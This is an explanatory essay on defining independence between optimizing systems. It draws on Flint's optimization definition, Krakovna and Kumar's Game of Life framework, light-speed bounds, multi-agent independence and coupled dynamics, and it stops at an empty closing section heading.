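# When do two optimizing systems count as independent?

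## What is an optimizing system, and why ask whether two are independent?

An optimizing system is a physical or computational process that moves from many starting states to a small set of end states and recovers when disturbed. Examples include a ball rolling into a valley, a growing tree, and a team of builders together with their bricks and blueprint. The concept is used in the study of agency to describe goal-directed behaviour without first assuming a mind that has the goal.

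Under this definition, a growing tree and a rock next to it, treated as one system, also count as an optimizing system, because from many starting states the pair moves to the few in which the tree has reached full size. The rock makes no difference. By the same reasoning, almost any collection of things that contains an optimizing system is itself an optimizing system. This is not a contradiction, but it makes the concept hard to use for counting the optimizing systems in a world or looking at one of them by itself. Doing either requires a test of when two optimizing systems are separate.

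### States, attractors and basins

A state of a system is a complete description of it at one moment, and the state space is the set of all its possible states. For a ball in a simple trough-shaped valley, the state is two numbers, the ball's position and its velocity. The dynamics is the rule that takes each state to the next one. A trajectory is the sequence of states produced by applying that rule repeatedly from a starting state.

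With some friction, every trajectory that starts with the ball at rest on the slopes ends with it motionless at the bottom. Mathematicians call this end an attractor, which is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and do not leave. All the starting states that lead there make up the attractor's basin of attraction. The ridge is the boundary of this basin, and a ball released on the far side will roll into another valley.

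Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, an essay written while Flint lived in a monastic community in the Berkeley hills, gives a numerical example with the same shape. A short program looks for the square root of two by keeping a current estimate x and repeatedly moving it downhill on the function (x² − 2)², which is lowest where x² equals 2. Each round replaces x with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2).

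Starting from 1, the estimate moves to 1.004 and keeps rising until it settles at 1.41421. Suppose someone uses a debugger to overwrite the estimate with 3 halfway through. The next round gives 2.916, and the estimate gradually falls to the same answer as before. Most programs give a wrong answer or crash if someone changes a variable they are using, but this one recovers.

The basin here is smaller than Flint's description of it, which includes every number that the computer can represent. With this step size, starting at −1 leads to minus the square root of two, and starting at 30 makes each correction overshoot by more than the last, so the estimate diverges. The main part of the basin runs from zero to a little under 16, so even a program of a few lines has a basin whose limits have to be worked out.

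### Flint's definition

Flint's essay defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve from any state in a basin of attraction towards a smaller set of states, the target set, and keeps heading for that set when something perturbs it on the way. The system must be closed off from outside help and contain both the thing being steered and whatever steers it. For the builders, this means a sealed chamber with the people, the blueprint, food, lighting and materials inside. If something knocks down a wall during the night, the builders will rebuild it the next day. The definition doesn't require us to decide whether the people or the blueprint are doing the optimizing.

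The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier defined optimization as a process that brings part of the world into a state that ranks high in an agent's preferences and would hardly ever come about by itself. That definition starts from an agent. Daniel Filan had pointed out that some definitions in this area absurdly count a bottle cap as an optimizer, because it keeps the water in the bottle, and the arrangements with all the water inside are a tiny fraction of those possible without the cap.

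A bottle of water is not an optimizing system on Flint's definition. Its basin and its target set both consist of the states with the water inside the bottle, so the system doesn't move from a larger set of states to a smaller one. A water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. A satellite is not an optimizing system either, because after a nudge it follows a new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one. Billiard balls in motion do come to rest, but if one of them is moved, they come to rest somewhere else, so they have no target that stays the same after a disturbance.

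The tree counts as an optimizing system. In a cube of space a hundred metres on a side, containing soil, air and one tree, nearly all possible arrangements of the atoms are a haze of gas. The basin is the tiny fraction of arrangements that contain a viable tree, from a seed upwards, and the target set is the even smaller fraction in which the tree has grown as large as it can. If you cut off a branch, the tree will end up with a different shape, which is also in the target set. If you cut it down at the base, it will grow a new trunk.

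Systems can satisfy this definition to very different degrees, so Flint adds ways to measure them. One is robustness, which is how many dimensions the system can be disturbed along, and how far, before it stops moving toward its target. A ball in a valley will still roll to the bottom if its position or speed is changed, but not if a barrier blocks the slope. If we add a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom, the combined system can handle barriers too, because the robot can carry the ball over them. But it is also fragile in new ways, since flipping a single bit in the robot's memory may disable it.

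Retargetability is the possibility of giving the system a different target through a microscopic change. The robot is highly retargetable, because changing a few memory cells would make it take the ball to the top of the hill. The ball alone cannot be retargeted this way. A tree is in between, because retargeting it would require editing the genes in all of its cells at once.

Duality, the remaining measure, is the extent to which one can tell the engine of optimization apart from its object. A robot is clearly separate from the vase it moves, but a tree has no such division. Its DNA can't be singled out as the engine, because DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cell and the rest of the tree, and damage to the copy in one cell hardly affects the tree's growth.

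Duality might look like the measure that would tell one optimizing system from another, but it does a different job. It separates the steering part from the steered part within a single system. If two robots are moving two vases in the same room, a high score for duality leaves open whether the room contains one optimizing system or two. Flint was in any case wary of picking out parts. Filan had also asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money, given that the person would earn nothing without it, and Flint's reply was that such questions have no answer in general. One should drop the notion of an optimizer and ask whether the overall system is an optimizing system. (The word has survived anyway as a shorthand for "optimizing system", which is harmless as long as it refers to the whole system and not to the part that steers.)

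I think the gap is easiest to see in that reply.

The definition determines whether a chosen system is an optimizing system, but not which system to choose. The tree and the rock beside it, taken together as one system, qualify as readily as the tree alone.

The contents of any sealed chamber eventually become a uniform gas, so strictly speaking no system keeps moving toward its target forever. Flint suggests we could instead say that a system optimizes up to some time T. We can then ask whether two systems can affect each other before T.

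### The Game of Life

In physical examples, it is hard to say exactly which states lie in a basin or what counts as a perturbation. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, 2021) defines optimization in a world small enough for the definitions to be written out. The work was motivated by AI safety. Research on artificial agents usually fixes a boundary in advance between agent and environment, with observations and actions passing across it. Krakovna and Kumar did not expect such a boundary to hold for highly capable agents, so they wanted a setting without one built in.

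The mathematician John Horton Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970, as Peña and Sayama recount in *A Life Worth Mentioning*. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at the same moment by a fixed local rule. The grid is square and infinite, and each cell is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes alive. Every other cell is dead at the next step. The game has no players and no randomness, so the first arrangement determines everything that follows.

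A two-by-two square of live cells, called a block, never changes. Each of its cells has three live neighbours and survives, and no dead cell around it has more than two, so none comes alive. Patterns that never change are called still lifes. A glider is a group of five live cells that re-forms one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. An eater is a still life that destroys a glider that hits it at the right place, then regrows any part the collision damaged.

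Krakovna and Kumar match these with Flint's examples. The block corresponds to the bottle cap because it merely persists. The glider corresponds to the satellite because a collision can redirect it, and it will not resume its old course. The eater corresponds to the ball in the valley because many different starting boards end with only the eater on the board. They also imagine a "mobile eater" that would roam the board consuming other patterns, as a counterpart to the ball with a robot.

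### Robust for P within C

A pattern assigns "alive" or "dead" to every cell of the infinite board, so it is one complete state of the world. It is finite if only finitely many of its cells are alive. Krakovna and Kumar represent an agent as a finite pattern p and its surroundings as another pattern c, the context. Both are the same kind of object, which fits a world where agents are made of the same stuff as everything else.

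To ask how p would fare in various surroundings, one needs a way of inserting it. A third pattern, the mask m, works as a stencil: where the mask is alive, the board takes its cells from p, and everywhere else it takes them from c. The authors call this operation instantiation. Writing c(p) for the resulting board, the cell in column i and row j is

c(p)(i, j) = p(i, j) if m(i, j) is alive, and c(i, j) otherwise.

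By default, the mask covers the live cells of p and the ring of cells directly around them. Instantiation makes it meaningful to ask what this pattern would do somewhere else, which is otherwise unclear in a deterministic world where each thing has only its actual location. In the discussion under the post, the authors added that the mask matters only at the moment of insertion. Finding the agent again later would require another operation, which they had not worked out. The definitions therefore supply a boundary between p and its surroundings at step zero but not afterwards.

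Applying the rules of the game repeatedly to c(p) produces an endless sequence of boards, called the computation seeded at c(p). A property P is a set of boards. A computation achieves P if at least one board in the sequence belongs to P, and it fixes P if every board from some step onwards belongs to P. If a glider passes over a marked cell, the computation achieves the property "the marked cell is alive" but does not fix it. If no computation can leave P after entering it, achieving P and fixing P are equivalent.

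In their central definition, Krakovna and Kumar call a pattern p robust for a target set P within a set of contexts C if, for every context c in C, the computation seeded at c(p) achieves P. The variety of contexts in C stands in for perturbations. For example, a glider that will hit p after fifty steps is already on the board at the start, so it is part of a context. Nobody intervenes from outside the computation, as the person with the debugger did, and Krakovna and Kumar thought there are probably outside interventions that no context can reproduce.

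For a given pattern p and property P, the basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts within which p is robust for P. For a given p and set of contexts C, the minimal property is the smallest P for which p is robust within C. This is roughly the goal an observer would ascribe to the pattern after seeing it in those contexts.

If p is an eater, C can contain one context for each distance from which a glider might approach it along the right diagonal. Each context gives a different starting board, but all of them lead to the same final board. The glider collides with the eater and disappears, and the eater repairs itself and is left alone on the board. Since an eater is a still life, the board never changes again. The minimal property is therefore {p}, which has one member even though C has infinitely many. If p is instead a block, and its contexts are other still lifes placed clear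 of it, nothing moves. Each context then leads to a different final board, so the minimal property has as many members as C.

The post at first described the eater as robust against any spaceship (a travelling pattern) moving in its direction. A commenter pointed out that it can only deal with gliders on one particular diagonal, and perhaps only if they arrive in the right phase of their four-step cycle. The same commenter objected that the glider contexts could not be the eater's whole basin, because many patterns extinguish themselves. If one of these starts far enough from an eater not to disturb it, the board also ends up with the eater alone. Krakovna and Kumar corrected the text, which now describes the basin as a superset of the glider contexts. These self-extinguishing patterns cause the problem discussed below.

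The authors leave open how large C must be, and how small P, for p to count as an optimizing system. A larger C and a smaller P make a pattern seem more like an optimizer, but the authors had found no clearly correct measure of size. Possible measures are the number of boards in a set, the number of live cells, and Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.

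A pattern p is retargetable for a set of possible goals if there is one set of contexts C such that, for each goal, some small change to p yields a pattern that is robust for that goal within C. For example, a glider gun emits a stream of gliders, and rotating it sends them to a different quarter of the board. Krakovna and Kumar suspect that there is a tradeoff between retargetability and robustness. If a small change can give a pattern a new goal, then some contexts will contain something that makes that change, and the pattern is no longer robust for the old goal within those contexts.

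### The empty board

The post originally included another optimizing system, the empty board. A commenter doubted that "death" could be a target in Flint's sense, because there are so many ways to be dead. Krakovna and Kumar replied that they meant a single target state, the board with no live cells, and a basin of boards with only very small groups of live cells.

In the Game of Life, a live cell with fewer than two live neighbours dies at the next step, so single cells and isolated pairs both die. A dead cell needs three live neighbours to come alive. If any number of single cells and pairs are scattered far enough apart that no dead cell touches three live ones, the board will be empty after one step. Many starting configurations therefore lead to the same end state, and if someone later adds a few more stray cells, those vanish too. This seems to meet Flint's criteria at least as well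 as the ball in the valley does.

But the argument does not depend on the rest of the board being empty. Let p be any finite pattern, whether a block, a glider or a random mess, and let C be the set of contexts that consist of scattered single cells and pairs, all well clear of p. After one step the scattered cells have died, and the board is exactly what p alone would have produced. So within C, p is robust for a property P whose only member is that board. C is infinite, and P could not be smaller without being empty. Every finite pattern passes the test, including the block, which was supposed to be the counterpart of the bottle cap.

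Krakovna and Kumar withdrew the example when they noticed this. The post now includes a note that any finite pattern is an optimizing system by this criterion, "which is not very interesting".

Replacing "achieves" with "fixes" would not help much. A block still fixes the property whose only member is the lone block, and a blinker, a row of three live cells that flips between horizontal and vertical, fixes a property with two members. A more promising objection is that p does nothing here. The strays would have died without it, whereas a glider heading for an eater would have flown on forever without the eater. One could therefore count only contexts in which p's presence changes the outcome.

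That would disqualify the idle block, but it would also exclude the empty part of the board, which has about as good a claim to be an optimizing system as the valley. Stray cells there reliably disappear, and Flint's account doesn't require an agent to remove them, since there is no agent in the valley either. On this view, the mistake was to credit the empty region's robustness to the pattern next to it, and we need a way of dividing up the board.

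A commenter in the same discussion took roughly this line. Counting every finite pattern seemed fine to the commenter, even if most are dull, and the result might hint that "some notion of independence or orthogonality of optimizing systems" was missing. With such a notion, one could split the board into separate optimizers and analyse each alone, without denying that the empty part is one. The commenter gave the examples of two planets falling towards each other far away from Earth, and a lone live cell far away from an eater, and also granted that two independent optimizers together form another optimizer.

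This suggestion comes from a comment thread, without a definition or a proof. It also equates independence, which concerns what influences what, with orthogonality, which concerns directions in the state space, and the two may not coincide. The suggestion therefore leaves open what would make two optimizers independent. It also leaves open whether the two together always form a further optimizer, as the commenter assumed, and whether a test that can handle an eater and a stray cell on an otherwise empty board would still give usable answers in a large system, where most parts eventually affect most others.

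## When does distance keep two optimizers apart?

The simplest test of independence is whether two systems are too far apart to interfere with each other. They are causally separated over some period if no influence can pass between them before the period ends. Applying the test requires knowing how far apart the systems are and how fast an influence can travel, but not what either system does or which states it moves toward.

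In the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours, so nothing can move faster than one cell per step in any of the eight directions. This is the speed of a chess king making one move per step, and *The Game of Life, Part I* (Gardner, 1970) reports that Conway called it the "speed of light".

### A distance theorem for the Game of Life

Let the distance between two cells be the number of king's moves from one to the other, so a diagonal move counts as one. After one step, a cell's state depends on the cells within distance 1. Each of those depends in turn on the cells within distance 1 of it, so after two steps the original cell's state depends on a five-by-five square. Each further step adds a ring, so after n steps a cell's state depends only on the cells within distance n, which form a square of (2n + 1)² cells. For ten steps, that is 441 cells of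 the infinite board.

If two patterns, A and B, are on an otherwise empty board, and every live cell of A is more than 2n from every live cell of B, then no cell x can be within distance n of live cells of both patterns. Otherwise, a path through x would connect a live cell of A to a live cell of B in at most 2n moves.

Suppose B is the one with no live cells within distance n of x. The square that determines x's state after n steps then looks as it would if B did not exist, so x ends up in the state that A alone would have produced. B alone would have left x dead, since an empty square stays empty. The same reasoning works with A and B swapped. After n steps, and at every earlier step, the live cells are therefore those that A alone would have produced plus those that B alone would have produced.

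### The eater and the lone cell

The commenter who proposed looking for a notion of independence gave the example of an eater with a single live cell some way off. The eater has seven live cells:

```
OO..
O.O.
..O.
..OO
```

With rows numbered downwards from 0 and columns from left to right, these are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,2), (2,2), (3,2) and (3,3). The lone cell is at (−3,0), three rows above the top left corner, so its distance from the eater is 3. The theorem therefore applies with n = 1, and for one step each evolves as if the other were absent. In that step the lone cell dies and the eater stays as it is. One step of separation is enough to keep them apart permanently, because the eater is then alone on the board and will never change.

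If the lone cell is one row closer, at (−2,0), this no longer works. The dead cells at (−1,0) and (−1,1) now each have three live neighbours (the lone cell and the eater's two top cells), so both come alive as the lone cell dies. Then (0,0) has four live neighbours and (0,1) has five, so the eater loses both top cells at the next step.

Losing cells does not necessarily destroy an eater. An eater recovers from a glider in only four steps, according to the *Eater 1* entry in LifeWiki, an online encyclopedia of the Game of Life. Finding out whether this eater recovers would take a simulation.

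This matches the commenter's condition that the lone cell be more than two cells away from any live cell of the eater. But the condition is stricter than it has to be. A lone cell at (5,5) is also at distance 2, diagonally below the eater's last cell. The only dead cell that touches both is (4,4), which has two live neighbours and stays dead, so the lone cell disappears without affecting the eater. Causal separation is therefore sufficient but not necessary for independence in the Game of Life.

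The case of (−2,0) also shows why the theorem has a factor of two. The disruption began in the empty cells between the lone cell and the eater. During the first step, the lone cell was too far away to influence the eater, and all seven of the eater's cells survived.

### A slower limit through empty space

No influence can travel faster than the speed of light, and a finite pattern spreading into empty space cannot sustain that speed. Conway proved a tighter limit for such patterns in 1970, and Nathaniel Johnston wrote out the proof in *Spaceship Speed Limits in "B3" Life-Like Cellular Automata* (2009).

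If the board's diagonal lines are numbered in order and every live cell starts on line 0 or behind it, a cell on line 1 has only three neighbours that can be alive at the start. It comes alive at step 1 only if all three are alive. A cell on line 2 has only one such neighbour, so it stays dead at step 1.

No cell X on line 2 can be alive at step 2. It would need three live neighbours at step 1, and the only candidates are two cells on line 1, U and V, and one on line 0, C. For U and V to have come alive, each needed all three of its neighbours behind the front to be alive at the start. C is one of those neighbours for both, and the other four all touch C. C would therefore have started with at least four live neighbours and died of overcrowding at step 1, leaving X without the three it needs. Cells beyond line 2 have even fewer candidates, so they can't be alive at step 2 either.

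The front therefore advances by at most one diagonal line every two steps. A glider travels exactly at this limit, because it moves one cell diagonally every four steps and crosses two lines in doing so. For a spaceship, the limit is a quarter of the speed of light diagonally and half the speed of light horizontally or vertically.

A commenter on Krakovna and Kumar's post gave the same limit as one cell every two steps, counting distance as the sum of the horizontal and vertical moves.

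This keeps patterns separate for longer than the general theorem guarantees. Suppose 100 empty diagonal lines lie between two patterns. Each front crosses at most one line every two steps, so the gap shrinks by about one line per step, and more than 90 steps must pass before the patterns can interact. If the patterns are directly opposite each other across the gap, the general theorem guarantees only 25 steps of separation.

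The tighter limit depends on details of the game, though. Johnston shows that it can fail under similar rules in which cells survive with four or five live neighbours, where the diagonal limit is a third of the speed of light instead of a quarter. The tighter limit also requires patterns to be finite. A reader of Johnston's article had a version of the game in which opposite edges of the screen join, so a line across it has no ends. The reader reported that such a line with a few extra cells on one side sweeps the screen at the full speed of light.

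Most importantly, the space between the optimizers must be empty. In October 2002, Jason Summers discovered a reaction that travels at the speed of light along a row of beehives, a common six-cell still life, according to the *Lightspeed wire* entry in Life Lexicon, a glossary of the game. He built a working telegraph from it the following year. If a row of beehives lies between two optimizers, only the general theorem is safe to use.

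### Colliding planets

In the commenter's other example, people go about their lives on Earth while two planets fall towards each other in a star system 20 light-years away. The commenter treats the two planets as an optimizing system whose target is the collision, and counts that system as independent of Earth if the planets take less than 20 years to collide.

In relativity, no influence travels faster than light. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, so the example would fail there. Physicists describe the limit with light cones. An event is a particular place at a particular moment. Its future light cone contains every event that a signal from it could reach at the speed of light or slower, and its past light cone contains every event from which such a signal could have reached it. They are called cones because, if you draw time running upwards and space with only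 two dimensions, the spreading circle of light from a flash traces out a cone. If two events lie outside each other's light cones, neither can affect the other.

Suppose the collision is 15 years away. Its past light cone, cut at the present moment, is a ball with a radius of 15 light-years around the place where the planets will meet. Earth is five light-years outside that ball, so nothing anyone on Earth does from now on can bring the collision forward or prevent it. In the Game of Life, the square of (2n + 1)² cells is likewise the past light cone of one cell at step n, cut at step zero.

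The distance theorem and the commenter give different time limits, and both are right because their targets differ. The theorem requires a separation of more than 2n for n steps, which by analogy would protect the planets for less than 10 years. The commenter allows almost 20, because the planets' target concerns only the planets, and an influence from Earth needs 20 years to reach them. But influences from Earth and from the planets can meet halfway after 10 years, and from then on the region between them may contain things that neither would have produced alone. The eater's target was a board containing only the eater, so what happens between the two systems matters and the larger distance is needed.

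### When the separation ends

If the planets needed 25 years to collide, a signal sent from Earth today would arrive five years before the collision, and the test could no longer rule out interference. The test therefore depends on whether an influence can cross the gap before the system reaches its target. This fits Flint's suggestion that a system optimizes only up to some time T. The same two systems can also be independent for a target they reach quickly but not for one they reach slowly.

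The distinction between achieving a property and fixing it matters here too. Once the planets have collided, no later signal can change the fact that they did. But if the target is for the wreckage to keep circling the star undisturbed, 20 years of separation protects it for only 20 years. A target that has to hold forever needs permanent separation, or some other reason why the two systems will not interfere with each other.

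In some cases in the Game of Life, the theorem can guarantee independence forever. If two still lifes are at distance 3, the theorem guarantees that they are independent for one step. Neither pattern moves or sends anything out, so the board is unchanged after that step and the theorem can be applied again, without end. In general, the guarantee ends well before any contact has to happen, and in a crowded world it may end almost at once.

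### Shared pasts and gliders in transit

Systems that are now too far apart to interact can still resemble each other because of something that happened earlier. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued that when two events tend to occur together and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the example of English and Spanish. Many common English words that begin with f have Spanish counterparts that begin with p, such as "father" and "padre" or "foot" and "pie". The two languages developed more or less independently after their lineages split, but the correlation remains because both descend from Proto-Indo-European.

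Reichenbach's example was a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady sometimes fall ill on the same night because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is tainted one night in ten, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is tainted and 0.1 if it isn't. Each is ill on 17 per cent of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 2.9 per cent of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3 per cent. The correlation disappears once we know whether the food was tainted. On tainted nights, the leading man's illness gives no further information about the leading lady's, and the same is true on other nights.

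The Game of Life has no randomness, so a correlation there can only come from the choice of starting boards. A collision might, depending on how it begins, send out either two gliders in opposite directions or none. If the set of contexts includes both possibilities, anyone who sees the eastbound glider can infer the westbound one, although the two will never meet. Separating correlation from influence requires varying the two sides independently and including boards with only one of the gliders. On those boards, each glider behaves as it does when both are present.

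Someone analysing two optimizers one at a time can ignore the correlation, because changing one still does nothing to the other. But the correlation can easily mislead someone who has only a record of how both behaved and wants to use it to tell whether they are independent.

The natural remedy is to condition on the shared past. In a deterministic world this always works if one knows the complete state when the systems separated, but in a world with real chance it may not. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory in which a process makes a useful chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant exactly when it succeeds. Even given that the process has started, the two products occur together with probability 0.8, rather than the 0.64 that independence would give. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists. The case that people take more seriously comes from quantum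 mechanics, where measurements on entangled particles also seem to violate Reichenbach's principle.

Besides leaving a correlation, a shared past can leave an influence that has yet to arrive. If the planets are 20 light years from Earth and will collide in 15 years, nothing anyone does on Earth from now on can affect them before the collision, but a beam of light that left Earth six years ago will reach them a year before it. Separation from now on doesn't protect the planets from that beam.

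The equivalent in the Game of Life is a context with a glider already heading for the pattern. Suppose an eater is a thousand cells from a glider gun, and one of the gun's gliders is ten cells from the eater. Whether the gun and the eater count as causally separated for the next hundred steps depends on how we classify the glider. If it is part of the gun's pattern, the distance is ten cells and they fail the test. If it is a third object, they pass, even though the glider is about to hit the eater.

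One way to avoid the ambiguity is to require that everything else on the board, not just the other optimizer, be far enough away in every context in the set. This is safe, but it makes the test very demanding. It would also exclude the contexts that made the eater interesting, because we can see what an eater does only when something reaches it.

### One-way separation

Distance is the same in both directions, but influence can run in only one. A glider flying away through empty space is already at the speed limit, so nothing that starts behind it can catch it by the same route, though it can still hit whatever lies ahead. Similarly, when a glider gun fires at a well-placed eater, the eater's behaviour depends on the gun because every glider hits it, but the gun fires exactly as it would if the eater were absent.

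Luo, Liao and Meyer (2021), in *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Agents' Independence in Self-organizing Multi-agent Systems*, define this one-way relation for groups of agents. In their model, all agents act at the same time, and each follows a local rule that specifies which agents it takes information from in a given state and how it acts in response. A group is an independent component in a state if none of its members takes information from anyone outside the group, though the group may still send information out. Their practical reason for wanting this concept is that if a group brings about a result independently, anyone who wants a different result has to change that group's behaviour, not that of the agents outside it.

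Luo and colleagues give an example of two trains at opposite ends of a tunnel with room for one. Each train can go or wait. At the start, both communicate how urgent their journeys are, and the more urgent one goes first, with ties going to train 1. Neither train is an independent component then, because each uses information from the other, but the pair is. Once one train is through, the other takes information only from itself and becomes an independent component. Because whether a train is an independent component can change from one state to the next, they also define components over whole sequences of states, where the condition has to hold throughout.

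If two independent components overlap, the agents they share also form an independent component. An agent that belongs to both takes no information from outside the first component and none from outside the second. Everyone outside the overlap is outside at least one of the components, so the agent takes no information from any of them.

This proof implies that, if the number of agents is finite, each agent has exactly one smallest independent component containing it. That component consists of the members common to all the independent components that contain the agent. This definition therefore determines which system to pick out, which Flint's could not do. To find the component in practice, one would draw an arrow from each agent to every agent that takes information from it, then trace the arrows backwards from the chosen agent until no new agents turn up.

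The method requires someone to have specified which agents take information from which. In the Game of Life, each cell takes information from its eight neighbours at every step. If the cells are the agents, an independent component that contains one cell must also contain its neighbours, then their neighbours, and eventually the whole board. A smaller system counts as independent only if we limit the number of steps, as causal separation does, or treat whole patterns as the agents, which requires already having a way to divide up the board.

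Taking no input also differs from being able to reach a target without help. Luo and colleagues call a group semantically independent for a result if it secures that result by following its rules, whatever the other agents do. This is close to robustness in the Game of Life, with the other agents' behaviour in place of the context. An agent that can secure a result alone but consults another agent first is semantically independent but not an independent component. Conversely, if two agents never communicate but a result requires both to act, each is an independent component, but neither is semantically independent for that result.

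Combining the two requirements, the authors look for the smallest group that takes no input from outside and secures the result. They claim that two different groups of this kind never overlap if they secure the same result, which would make optimizers easier to count. But their proof assumes that when two groups each secure a result, the members they share also secure it, and that does not follow. Suppose two people watch the same clock, and each will switch on the same lamp when it strikes ten. Either person is enough to get the lamp lit, and neither can stop the other. The clock and either person therefore form a smallest group. These two groups share only the clock, which cannot switch on the lamp.

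## Do orthogonal subspaces mark out independent optimizers?

A test based on distance works only once we know which things to measure between, and Luo and colleagues likewise start from a given list of agents. The commenter who gave the planets example also described it geometrically, starting from the state of the whole universe and looking for the parts inside it.

Classical mechanics describes each particle with six numbers, three for its position and three for its momentum (mass times velocity). The complete state of a universe of N particles is therefore one point in a space of 6N dimensions, called phase space. Some of these dimensions belong to particles in the two planets, and others to particles on Earth. The commenter called these two sets of dimensions orthogonal subspaces, and described the planets' subspace as an optimizing system independent of the Earth's.

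Two directions are orthogonal if they are at right angles, which means that the products of their matching coordinates add up to zero. Suppose a spring joins two particles on a line. Their joint state is (x₁, p₁, x₂, p₂), where x is position and p is momentum. A change to the first particle alone has the form (a, b, 0, 0), and a change to the second alone has the form (0, 0, c, d). Every product contains a zero, so the two directions are orthogonal.

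The calculation gives the same answer whether the spring is stiff, weak or missing. Orthogonality here only means that no particle is in both groups, so the northern and southern halves of a single planet also occupy orthogonal subspaces. In the commenter's example, the independence comes entirely from the added condition that the planets collide before anything from Earth can reach them.

### When the energy function splits

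What matters is whether the dynamics splits along with the coordinates. In classical mechanics without friction, a single function H, the total energy written in terms of positions and momenta, determines all the motion. Each position changes at the rate ∂H/∂p and each momentum at the rate −∂H/∂x. If H is a sum of two parts,

H = H₁(x₁, p₁) + H₂(x₂, p₂),

then H₂ drops out of every rate of change for the first particle, and H₁ drops out for the second. Each particle's future then depends only on its own present state, so the two are dynamically independent.

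The spring prevents this. If its stiffness is k, its energy is

½k(x₁ − x₂)² = ½kx₁² − kx₁x₂ + ½kx₂².

We can assign the terms in x₁² and x₂² to separate particles, but −kx₁x₂ belongs to both. This cross term makes the force on the first particle depend on the second particle's position. We therefore can't compute the next values of the first particle's two coordinates from those coordinates alone, because we also need x₂, which lies outside their subspace. Calling a subspace an optimizing system thus assumes that the dynamics splits, at least approximately.

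The same condition applies in quantum mechanics. If the energy is a sum of two parts, one for each subsystem, then each subsystem evolves independently of the other, even if the two start out correlated. The physicist Max Tegmark gives the proof, which goes back to John von Neumann, in *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (2014), and compares such subsystems to parallel universes that cannot communicate.

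A split rules out influence between two subsystems, but they can still be correlated. *Phenomenological quantum mechanics* (2025) therefore counts two subsystems as dependent if their energy contains a coupling term or if their joint starting state is not a product of separate states. A non-product starting state is the quantum counterpart of a shared past.

The Newtonian gravitational energy of the planets never splits exactly, because it contains a nonzero term −Gm₁m₂/r for every pair of particles, where r is the distance between them.

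The failure is tiny, though. At 20 light-years, the Earth's pull produces an acceleration of about 10⁻²⁰ metres per second squared. If the Earth vanished, then 20 years later each planet would be about two millimetres from where it would otherwise have been. Both would shift by almost the same amount, so this wouldn't affect whether they meet.

Only the difference between the Earth's pulls on the two planets matters. For planets a distance d apart on a line pointing towards an Earth of mass M at distance D, this difference is about 2GMd/D³. If d is 10⁹ metres, that gives 1.2 × 10⁻²⁸ metres per second squared. Over 20 years, it would change the gap between the planets by about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, less than the width of an atom. This estimate ignores the planets' attraction to each other. Two planets of the Earth's mass, released from rest 10⁹ metres apart, would collide in about two weeks, so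 the change due to the Earth's pull would actually be much smaller.

A practical test therefore has to allow small cross terms, and how small they must be depends on the target and the dynamics. Two planets on a collision course, each thousands of kilometres across, will still collide if one of them moves by less than an atom's width. But a nudge of that size to a pencil balanced on its point would grow until it determined which way the pencil fell.

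### Right angles without independence

Two small examples with friction or cooling, where there are attractors, show that neither orthogonality nor independence guarantees the other. Orthogonality might still be a useful sign of independence if the two usually occurred together.

Suppose two cups of tea stand in a cool room, and let x and y be their temperatures above that of the room. Each cup loses heat to the room at rate 1 and exchanges heat with the other at rate k. Writing x′ and y′ for the rates of change, we have

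x′ = −(1 + k)x + ky
y′ = kx − (1 + k)y.

Both cups end up at room temperature whatever temperatures they start at, so this is an optimizing system with the target x = y = 0. The x and y axes are at right angles, and each describes one cup, but the cups are independent only if k is zero. If k = 10, and the first cup starts 60 degrees above room temperature while the second starts at its target, room temperature, then after a tenth of a unit of time the first cup has cooled to about 31 degrees above room temperature and has warmed the second to about 23 degrees above it.

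Now add the two equations, and then subtract one from the other. The cross terms cancel, leaving

(x + y)′ = −(x + y)
(x − y)′ = −(1 + 2k)(x − y).

The sum decays at rate 1 and the difference at rate 1 + 2k, each regardless of the other's value. In the plane of the two temperatures, the sum corresponds to the direction (1, 1), where the cups are equally warm, and the difference to (1, −1), where one cup is as far above room temperature as the other is below it. Each direction spans an invariant subspace, meaning that a state that starts in it stays in it. For example, cups that start equally warm stay equally warm. The x axis is not invariant, because when only the first cup starts warm, the second warms up at once.

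The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also perpendicular. So the plane has two perpendicular pairs of directions, one coupled and the other independent, and we can't tell which is which from their angles.

### Independence without right angles

In the other example, a heater has just been switched off and its output is fading. Let y be the output and x the temperature of the room above that outdoors:

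x′ = −x + ky
y′ = −2y.

The heater affects the room, but the room has no effect on the heater. Here too there are two quantities that evolve independently. One is y, which decays at rate 2. The other is x + ky, and the equations give

(x + ky)′ = −x + ky − 2ky = −(x + ky),

so it decays at rate 1 whatever the value of y.

The invariant directions are (1, 0), where the heater's output is zero, and (−k, 1), where x + ky is zero. Their dot product is −k, so they are perpendicular only when k is zero. The lines cross at 45 degrees when k is 1 and at less than 6 degrees when k is 10, but the two quantities are equally independent in both cases.

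These angles also depend on the units. Suppose k is 1 when the heater's output is in kilowatts. If we switch to watts, y becomes a thousand times larger and k a thousand times smaller, so the lines cross at almost exactly 90 degrees, even though the room and the heater haven't changed. Phase space has the same problem, since there is no natural conversion between units of position and units of momentum. Whether a subspace is invariant does not depend on the units.

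One benefit of right angles between invariant directions is that, by Pythagoras's theorem, the distance to the target shrinks whenever every independent component shrinks. This holds for the cups but not for the heater with k = 10. Suppose the room starts at the outdoor temperature with the heater's output at 1. Both independent components shrink from the start, yet x climbs from 0 to 2.5 before falling again. Checking each component separately therefore cannot show whether the room will stay below 2.

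### Which division is the right one?

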